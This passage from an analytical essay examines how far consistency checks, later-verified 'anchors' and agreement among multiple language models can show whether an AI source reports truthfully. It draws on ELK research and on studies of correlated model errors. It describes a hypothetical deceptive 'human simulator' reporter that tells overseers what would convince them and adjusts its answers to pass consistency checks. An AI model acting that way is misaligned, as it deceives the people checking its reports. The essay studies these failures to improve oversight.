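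Harder anchors are still useful. Each new type rules out a dishonest reporter that easier ones would miss, and the engineer's test liner could expose a source that knows only what a casual observer would conclude. Christiano and colleagues want a method that will work however capable AI systems become, so they reject a method if they can find any possible case where it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show that a human simulator could arise, but not how often training produces one.

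Later experiments offer some encouragement. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers could usually recover the right answer from the models' activations, especially those in the middle layers, regardless of what the models wrote. But the researchers had planted these errors in models that otherwise answered normally. If a source has only a false belief about the clay, its activations contain no correct answer to recover.

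### Making the reporter's answers fit together

Christiano and colleagues also consider whether consistency checks could expose a human simulator, a reporter that answers each question by working out what would convince a person in that situation. Its answers may be inconsistent across situations. For example, two runs of the SmartVault might involve almost the same actions and footage, but the tampering might be obvious in one and invisible in the other. If the reporter mentions tampering only in the first, the checker has reason to suspect that it is reporting what people would notice.

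A statistical version of the check can work even when each answer seems reasonable. Suppose that when the SmartVault's computer shows a certain pattern of memory use, it has a 1% chance of stopping the thief and a 49% chance of tampering with the camera. Either event makes the diamond look safe, so it looks safe in about half of these runs. People can see the memory pattern but don't know that it helps with tampering, and they consider the two explanations equally likely.

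| Share of runs in which the reporter gives each answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The camera was tampered with | 49% | 25% |
| The thief was stopped | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.5% | 6% |

The human simulator almost never reports both events together, because either one is enough to explain the footage. But the two events are actually unrelated. A checker who compared many runs could notice this suspicious pattern in the reporter's answers, even if she couldn't tell what had happened in any single run.

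The breaker replies that a reporter could learn to "look consistent according to the checks that a human can apply". The reporter would start with the human simulator's answers, search for patterns like the one in the table, and change enough answers to remove those patterns without changing the forecast footage.

Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for taking this possibility seriously. First, they suspect that some such strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth, and people seem to need other principles, such as a preference for simple theories, to choose between consistent stories. Second, the strategy could take less computation than translating the predictor's knowledge honestly. The strategy requires information about where human expectations go wrong, which the reporter might learn from a model only twice as large as the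 one people use, even if the predictor is a trillion times as large.

The first reason is persuasive and close to the counting argument for premise 1. The second is much weaker, as Christiano and colleagues recognise when they call their overall argument "very far from watertight". If the checker picks situations at random, a cheating reporter may have to prepare for an enormous number of possible comparisons, and honesty may be the easiest way to pass. Christiano and colleagues think a consistency check that gives honest reporters a large advantage may exist, but they had not found one when they wrote.

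The Alignment Research Center's follow-up post, *ELK prize results*, discusses another attempt to make cheating harder, by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A reporter can defeat this by using that state as a source of randomness to choose one of the possible worlds that fit the observations. Its description of that world will match everything on camera but may be wrong about everything else.

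Christiano and colleagues thought the most promising approach was to ask *why* a reporter is consistent. A direct translator's answers fit together because the predictor already represents how objects behave, while a human simulator's fit together because it searches for explanations that people would accept. The researchers had no precise definition of such a reason, and finding one would probably involve examining the model's internal calculations. The engineer sees only the answers, so can't tell these two kinds of consistency apart.

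### Answers that become available later

Some questions become anchors only after the source has answered. The engineer can ask the source to predict next month's reading at each monitoring well, record the predictions and compare them with the actual readings. If the source repeats what she believes today, it will be wrong wherever she is wrong, and the comparison will expose the errors. The source also can't rely on a remembered answer if the event happens after its training data ended and it can't look up the result.

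Another advantage of later anchors over consistency probes is that a source can't pass an anchor just by avoiding contradictions. Suppose a false account gets one in ten measurable predictions wrong, while a true account gets them all right. If the engineer chooses the predictions at random and the instruments are accurate, 44 correct predictions favour the true account by about 100 to 1. If the false account got only one in a thousand wrong, she would need about 4,600 for the same odds. Neither number depends on how skilfully the source reasons from its false premise. By contrast, the number of consistency probes she needs grows without limit as the slip rates of true and false accounts converge.

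Next month's readings are easy to collect, but they may not help much with the question about year 40. If the solvent takes thirty years to get through the clay, an account in which it gets through and one in which it never does may both predict clean wells for decades. Those readings are like the value at 0 in the mod 7 example, which is correct for every consistent function.

An experiment lets her choose a more useful anchor. She could pack some of the clay into a tube, force the solvent through it under high pressure, and see within weeks whether the clay shrinks or cracks. Before starting, she should ask the source to predict the flow rate. She should also work out what rate she would expect if the source's answer about the liner were wrong. If the two rates are the same, she needs a different experiment. Even a good experiment on a carefully packed laboratory sample can't show how well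 the contractor compacted the real liner.

Even later observations can't expose a source that correctly predicts what people will discover. The human simulator in the SmartVault bases its answers on the forecast footage, which includes what the camera will show after the theft. Christiano and colleagues imagine a thief who puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later tears. If the simulator predicts the tear, it will say that the diamond is gone, because people will eventually find out. If it predicts that the screen will stay intact, it will say that the diamond is safe.

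The engineer is better placed than the owner of the diamond because people will eventually be able to observe the main thing she wants to know. A source that predicted her future observations perfectly would have to report any leak her wells were going to detect, but it might not mention one that would miss them all. She can reduce that risk by drilling more wells, which is a good precaution against a source that is merely mistaken. But Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on extra sensors when the AI system itself is searching for plans that could fool those sensors, since a sufficiently capable system might find a way around each new one.

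## Whether agreement between different models can replace the test

The engineer can establish only a few answers herself, but she can easily ask other AI systems. Although a source may keep its own answers consistent, it has no influence over the answers of a model that another company trained. If three such models all predict that the solvent won't get through the liner, that seems much better evidence than three answers from one model, though how much better depends on why they agree.

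### What agreeing witnesses prove

In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that matching reports from several unreliable witnesses can make a claim practically certain, provided that the witnesses report independently. Without that condition, he pointed out, a claim would gain support even when liars "got together and fudged their stories into agreement". He also required each report to have some credibility of its own. BonJour, who thought that coherence justifies our beliefs about the world, rejected that requirement and held that agreement among independent witnesses could create credibility where there had been none.

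Olsson (2002) proved Lewis right in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*. If two reports are independent and neither changes the probability of its own claim, then together they don't change the probability of the two claims either.

Roche's *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* gives an example in which ten suspects are equally likely to have committed a crime, and several witnesses independently name Smith. Suppose each witness names the culprit with probability c and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. A witness then names Smith with probability c if he is guilty and (1 − c)/9 if he is innocent, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 9c/(1 − c).

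| Chance that a witness names the culprit | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of one report | 1 | 2.25 | 9 |
| Probability of guilt after one report | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| After three matching reports | 10% | 56% | 98.8% |
| After ten matching reports | 10% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

When there are ten suspects, witnesses who are right 10% of the time do no better than chance, and their agreement is worthless however many of them there are. They are just as unlikely to all name Smith when he is guilty as when he is innocent. If each witness is right 20% of the time, a single one is still usually wrong, yet ten in agreement are almost conclusive. A witness's value also depends on the number of possible answers, so one who is right half the time is valuable when there are ten suspects but useless on a yes/no question.

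These figures assume conditional independence, which means that the reports are related only through what happened. Olsson distinguishes this from the idea that one report should give no hint of what the next will be. People who saw the same robbery tend to describe it alike, so after hearing one of them we expect the next to agree, but their reports can still be conditionally independent. A witness who copies another's statement violates this condition and adds no evidence.

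### No general scale of agreement

Sources often make different claims that fit together. One might report that the liner is thick, another that the solvent doesn't shrink this clay, and a third that the contractor compacted it well. A checker would like a measure of fit by which, if the sources are equally reliable, a set of claims that fits together better is always more likely to be true as a whole.

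Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, proved that no measure based on the probabilities of the claims can offer this guarantee. Suppose that independent sources each report one claim and that each report has a likelihood ratio of L. Let a₀ be the probability, before any reports, that all the claims are true, a₁ the probability that exactly one is false, and so on. For three claims, the probability that all are true after the reports is

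a₀ / (a₀ + a₁/L + a₂/L² + a₃/L³)

Here are two sets of claims from their paper, both with a 5% chance of being entirely true at the start.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| Probability that all are true, if L = 10 | 61% | 65% |
| Probability that all are true, if L = 2 | 17% | 15% |

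When the sources are good, the main danger is a single false claim, which is more likely in set A. When they are poor, there is also a serious danger of two false claims, which counts against set B. A coherence measure therefore gives the wrong order for good sources if it ranks A higher, and for poor sources if it ranks B higher. Bovens and Hartmann think their weakest assumption is that any two sets can be ranked by coherence.

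The differences in the example are small, so the theorem is no reason to ignore agreement. But it does mean that the engineer can't judge a set of reports by their fit alone and also has to know how good her sources are.

Roche argues that these results don't refute theories like BonJour's, because coherence theorists deny only that a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs. They can accept that beliefs have individual credibility, meaning that a person's holding a belief makes it more likely to be true. This is a good defence of the theory, but it doesn't help the engineer, who has to find out whether her sources are credible. A believer can benefit from having credible beliefs without knowing that they are credible.

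### Thirty answers from one witness

Repeated answers from one model are far from independent. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured this dependence using 2.5 million answers from fifteen open models to 529 questions asking for rough numerical estimates. They expressed each error in powers of ten and averaged answers across up to thirty copies of the same model.

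If a model's answers had been independent and equally likely to be too high or too low on each question, a team of thirty would have cut the error by 74–79%. The actual reduction was typically 1.7%, because the copies mostly missed in the same direction. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.906. A standard formula gives the number of independent answers that N correlated ones are worth:

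N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) = 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) ≈ 1.1

Answers from different models had an error correlation of 0.591, so thirty of them provide about as much evidence as 1.65 independent answers.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that, once they subtracted a model's average error on a question, the remaining errors in its separate answers were unrelated to each other. The answers were independent given the model's general view of the question. But Olsson's condition requires independence given the *truth*, and a wrong general view affects all thirty answers.

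Letting the copies confer made them agree far more but hardly improved their accuracy, as Lewis warned. They first answered separately, then twice read one another's answers and revised their own. By the end, the spread of answers within a team had fallen by 93%, while their shared error had barely changed.

These models were small by current standards, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Questions that ask for rough estimates may also bring out shared errors more than other questions do.

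### Why agreement rates can't reveal shared errors

A checker without the correct answers might hope to work out from the agreement rate how often her sources are wrong. Suppose three sources answer many yes/no questions, and any two of them agree on 82%. If each is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.82

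This rearranges to (1 − 2e)² = 0.64, so 1 − 2e is either 0.8 or −0.8, and each source is wrong on either 10% or 90% of questions. If the checker can assume her sources do better than chance, she can conclude that their error rate is 10% without knowing any of the correct answers.

With three sources, she doesn't have to assume equal error rates. For each pair, doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of the two sources' values of 1 − 2e. If A and B agree on 86% of questions, A and C on 77%, and B and C on 74%, the products are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.81, the square of A's value. A's value is therefore 0.9, which means A is wrong on 5% of questions.

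But the calculation fails if the sources share a wrong belief. Suppose all three share the same beliefs, which are false on 30% of the questions, and each gives the opposite of its belief on a random 10%. Two sources still agree when both or neither reverse their answers, which again happens 82% of the time, but each source is now wrong on 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of questions.

| | No shared false beliefs | Shared false beliefs on 30% |
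|---|---|---|
| Any two sources agree | 82% | 82% |
| All three agree | 73% | 73% |
| Each source is wrong | 10% | 34% |
| The majority is wrong | 2.8% | 31% |
| A unanimous answer is right | 99.9% | 70% |

The pattern of agreement is the same in both columns, so asking more questions wouldn't tell them apart. Adding similar sources wouldn't either, because the majority would settle on the shared belief. The same 82% agreement fits any error rate from 10% to 90%, depending on the share of false beliefs. Thirty anchors drawn at random from the same questions would usually distinguish the two cases, since a source would get about three wrong in the first and about ten in the second.

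### Two rates that matter

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied how many false beliefs real models share. They used answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models and about 14,000. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

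On the larger leaderboard the average was 42%, compared with 13% if the models had picked wrong options at random. On the smaller one it was 60%, compared with 33%. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of all the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on practically every one of these. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two.

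More accurate pairs chose the same wrong option more often, even after the researchers allowed for having the same developer. That sounds like premise 2 again, with agreement between models in place of consistency within one. But the value of agreement also depends on how often models are wrong *together*, which this measure leaves out. The likelihood ratio of agreement with a second model is

P(second is right, if first is right) / [P(second is wrong, if first is wrong) × P(same wrong answer, if both are wrong)]

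Kim and colleagues measured only the last of these probabilities. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time and give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions that both get wrong.

| | Errors fall on unrelated questions | Errors tend to coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Second is wrong, if first is wrong | 20% | 60% |
| Second agrees, if first is right | 80% | 90% |
| Second agrees, if first is wrong | 12% | 36% |
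| Likelihood ratio of agreement | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Probability of truth after agreement | 96% | 91% |

Agreement between better models could be stronger evidence that an answer is right, even if the models share more of their wrong answers. Suppose two models are each right 95% of the time, err independently of each other, and give the same wrong answer in 90% of the cases where both err. The second model would then be about 21 times as likely to agree with the first when the first is right as when it is wrong (0.95 / (0.05 × 0.9)).

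Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, using a measure that takes both rates into account. The measure subtracts the agreement expected from two models' accuracy alone from how often they actually agree, then scales the result so that 0 means they agree no more than independent models would and 1 means they always agree. On four-option questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on about 81.33%. If they actually agree on 90%, the measure is (0.90 − 0.8133) / (1 − 0.8133), or about 0.46. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.

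Some of the trend may come from faulty answer keys. If 2% of the reference answers are wrong and good models answer those questions correctly, those questions account for about a twentieth of the apparent errors for a model that scores 60%, but two fifths for a model that scores 95%. Better models would then appear to share more of their errors, even though their answers to those questions were correct.

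Some wrong options are also more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by using other models' answers to estimate how strongly each question draws models towards the same wrong answer. They tested 38 models, some of them recent, on ten benchmarks. Most pairs still shared more wrong answers than this stricter baseline predicted, but the excess was modest. It averaged about 0.09 to 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, depending on how similar the two models' writing was.

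The looser baseline is in some ways more relevant to the engineer. If a question leads every model to the same error, their agreement misleads her whether or not the models have anything else in common.

### Forecasts that miss together

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher figure for forecasts. Spiro had GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro give probabilities for 568 events whose outcomes were already known. All three models are now well behind the frontier. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the average correlation between the errors of each pair of models was 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three work like a single oracle with some noise.

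The correlation can't support that conclusion alone, because the same outcome enters both errors. Imagine two random-number generators that each output a number between 0 and 1 as a forecast, on questions where half the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and each generator's forecasts have a variance of 1/12. The correlation between the two sets of errors is therefore

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

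Two sources with nothing in common would therefore seem almost as dependent as the three models. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of shared error. Averaging their forecasts would still leave an overestimate of 11 points.

The errors in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study also involve a shared true value, but the researchers dealt with this more carefully. Every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, which alone would make their errors correlate. After the researchers removed that trend, the models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69.

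### Fifteen models and a vote

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested whether a vote can overcome shared errors. They gave fifteen models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, 305 multiple-choice questions without web access. The most common answer was correct 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was correct 90.5% of the time. Among the models that got a given question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option.

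Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. But finding that out took 305 questions with expert-checked answers. The fifteen models had an average accuracy of 74.6%, and the vote beat eleven of them. A checker with no anchors would have done better following the vote than picking a model at random.

They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and suggest that the models collectively knew the answers. This figure is very little evidence of that, because if fifteen models had guessed at random among four options, at least one would have been right on about 98.7% of the questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

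In the estimation study, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of the same model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. So in both studies, combining models helped people who didn't know which model to trust, but it couldn't replace finding a better one.

### Errors that a second model doesn't repeat

Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Qwen2.5 14B gave the same wrong answer every time on some questions, and Llama 3.1 70B gave that same answer every time on only 9.6% of them. This percentage measures something different from the 42% and 60% that Kim and colleagues found, which is why the results seem to contradict each other. Suppose one model makes 100 self-consistent errors, and a second model answers the same questions as follows.

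| Second model's answer | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Right | 60 |
| Wrong, but different from the first model's | 16 |
| The same wrong answer, though it changes when asked again | 14 |
| The same wrong answer every time | 10 |

Kim and colleagues' method would use only the 40 questions that both models got wrong and give 24 out of 40, or 60%. Tan and colleagues' method would use all 100 questions but count only the last row, giving 10%. The checker needs a third figure, 24%, which is how often the second model confirms a wrong answer when she asks it once. If it also confirms 90% of the first model's right answers, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.24, or 3.75. Asking the first model again would give a ratio of about 1, since it repeats all these errors.

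The studies also used different types of question. Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with at most nine wrong options, whereas the models in Tan and colleagues' study wrote their own answers and could be wrong in many more ways. The 9.6% also comes from a single pair of models.

Tan and colleagues then used a second model to detect errors that the first one repeats. They gave the second model each question and the first model's answer, and trained a classifier on its activations to judge whether the answer was right. They combined this classifier's score with the score of a similar classifier trained on the first model's activations. For Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87. When they trained the classifiers on trivia questions instead, it rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

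Part of the gain may come from consulting a better model rather than a different one. With Qwen2.5 7B as the first model, its own activations gave an AUROC of 0.825. Those of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B gave 0.874 alone and 0.879 when combined with Qwen's, so Qwen's activations added almost nothing. However, the smaller Llama 3.2 3B also helped, even though its activations were a slightly worse guide than Qwen's. They gave 0.813 alone but 0.845 when combined with Qwen's, so they must have contributed something that Qwen's lacked.

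The method requires answers already marked right or wrong and access to the second model's activations. The engineer has neither if she can only query commercial products.

### When a second model still helps

A second model is most useful when it disagrees. Two contradictory answers can't both be right, so the engineer knows to investigate. Models that share errors expose fewer mistakes this way, but their disagreements are just as informative.

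She should ask the second model for its own answer instead of asking it to grade the first one's. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5 72B mark other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. It judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B to be right and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A separate answer won't remove an error the models share, but it prevents the first answer from influencing the second.

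The second model can be weaker than the first. Goel and colleagues found that strong models trained on weaker models' answers improved more on tasks where the two differed more. They attribute this to the weaker model having learned some things that the stronger one hadn't.

Models from different companies are not necessarily independent, as the Google and Writer models show. Tieman and Markou suggest comparing how models write. They measured how much space a compression program saves by compressing two models' texts together instead of separately, after adjusting for how often each character appears. On the benchmarks, the excess of shared wrong answers averaged 0.167 for the pairs most alike by this measure and 0.086 for the least alike. Similarity of meaning did not help predict shared errors, with corresponding averages of 0.141 and 0.139. The relation between writing similarity and shared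 errors is fairly weak, so the comparison can help in choosing among candidate models but cannot establish that they are independent.

The most direct method is to give several models the same anchors and count how often they are wrong together. If two models each miss 10 of 100 anchors and their errors are independent, they will both miss about one of the same anchors. If they both miss six of the same anchors, their agreement is only slightly better evidence than a single answer. As with any use of anchors, this count is limited because models that err separately on questions the engineer can check may still err together on those she can't.

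She can also make the models more independent by giving them different evidence. If all three read the contractor's false record of how he compacted the clay, they may all reason correctly and still agree on the wrong answer. She could give the record to one model, the laboratory results to another and the readings from the monitoring wells to a third, and ask each whether the liner is sound. The models would still share much of what they learned in training, but the false record could mislead only one of them.
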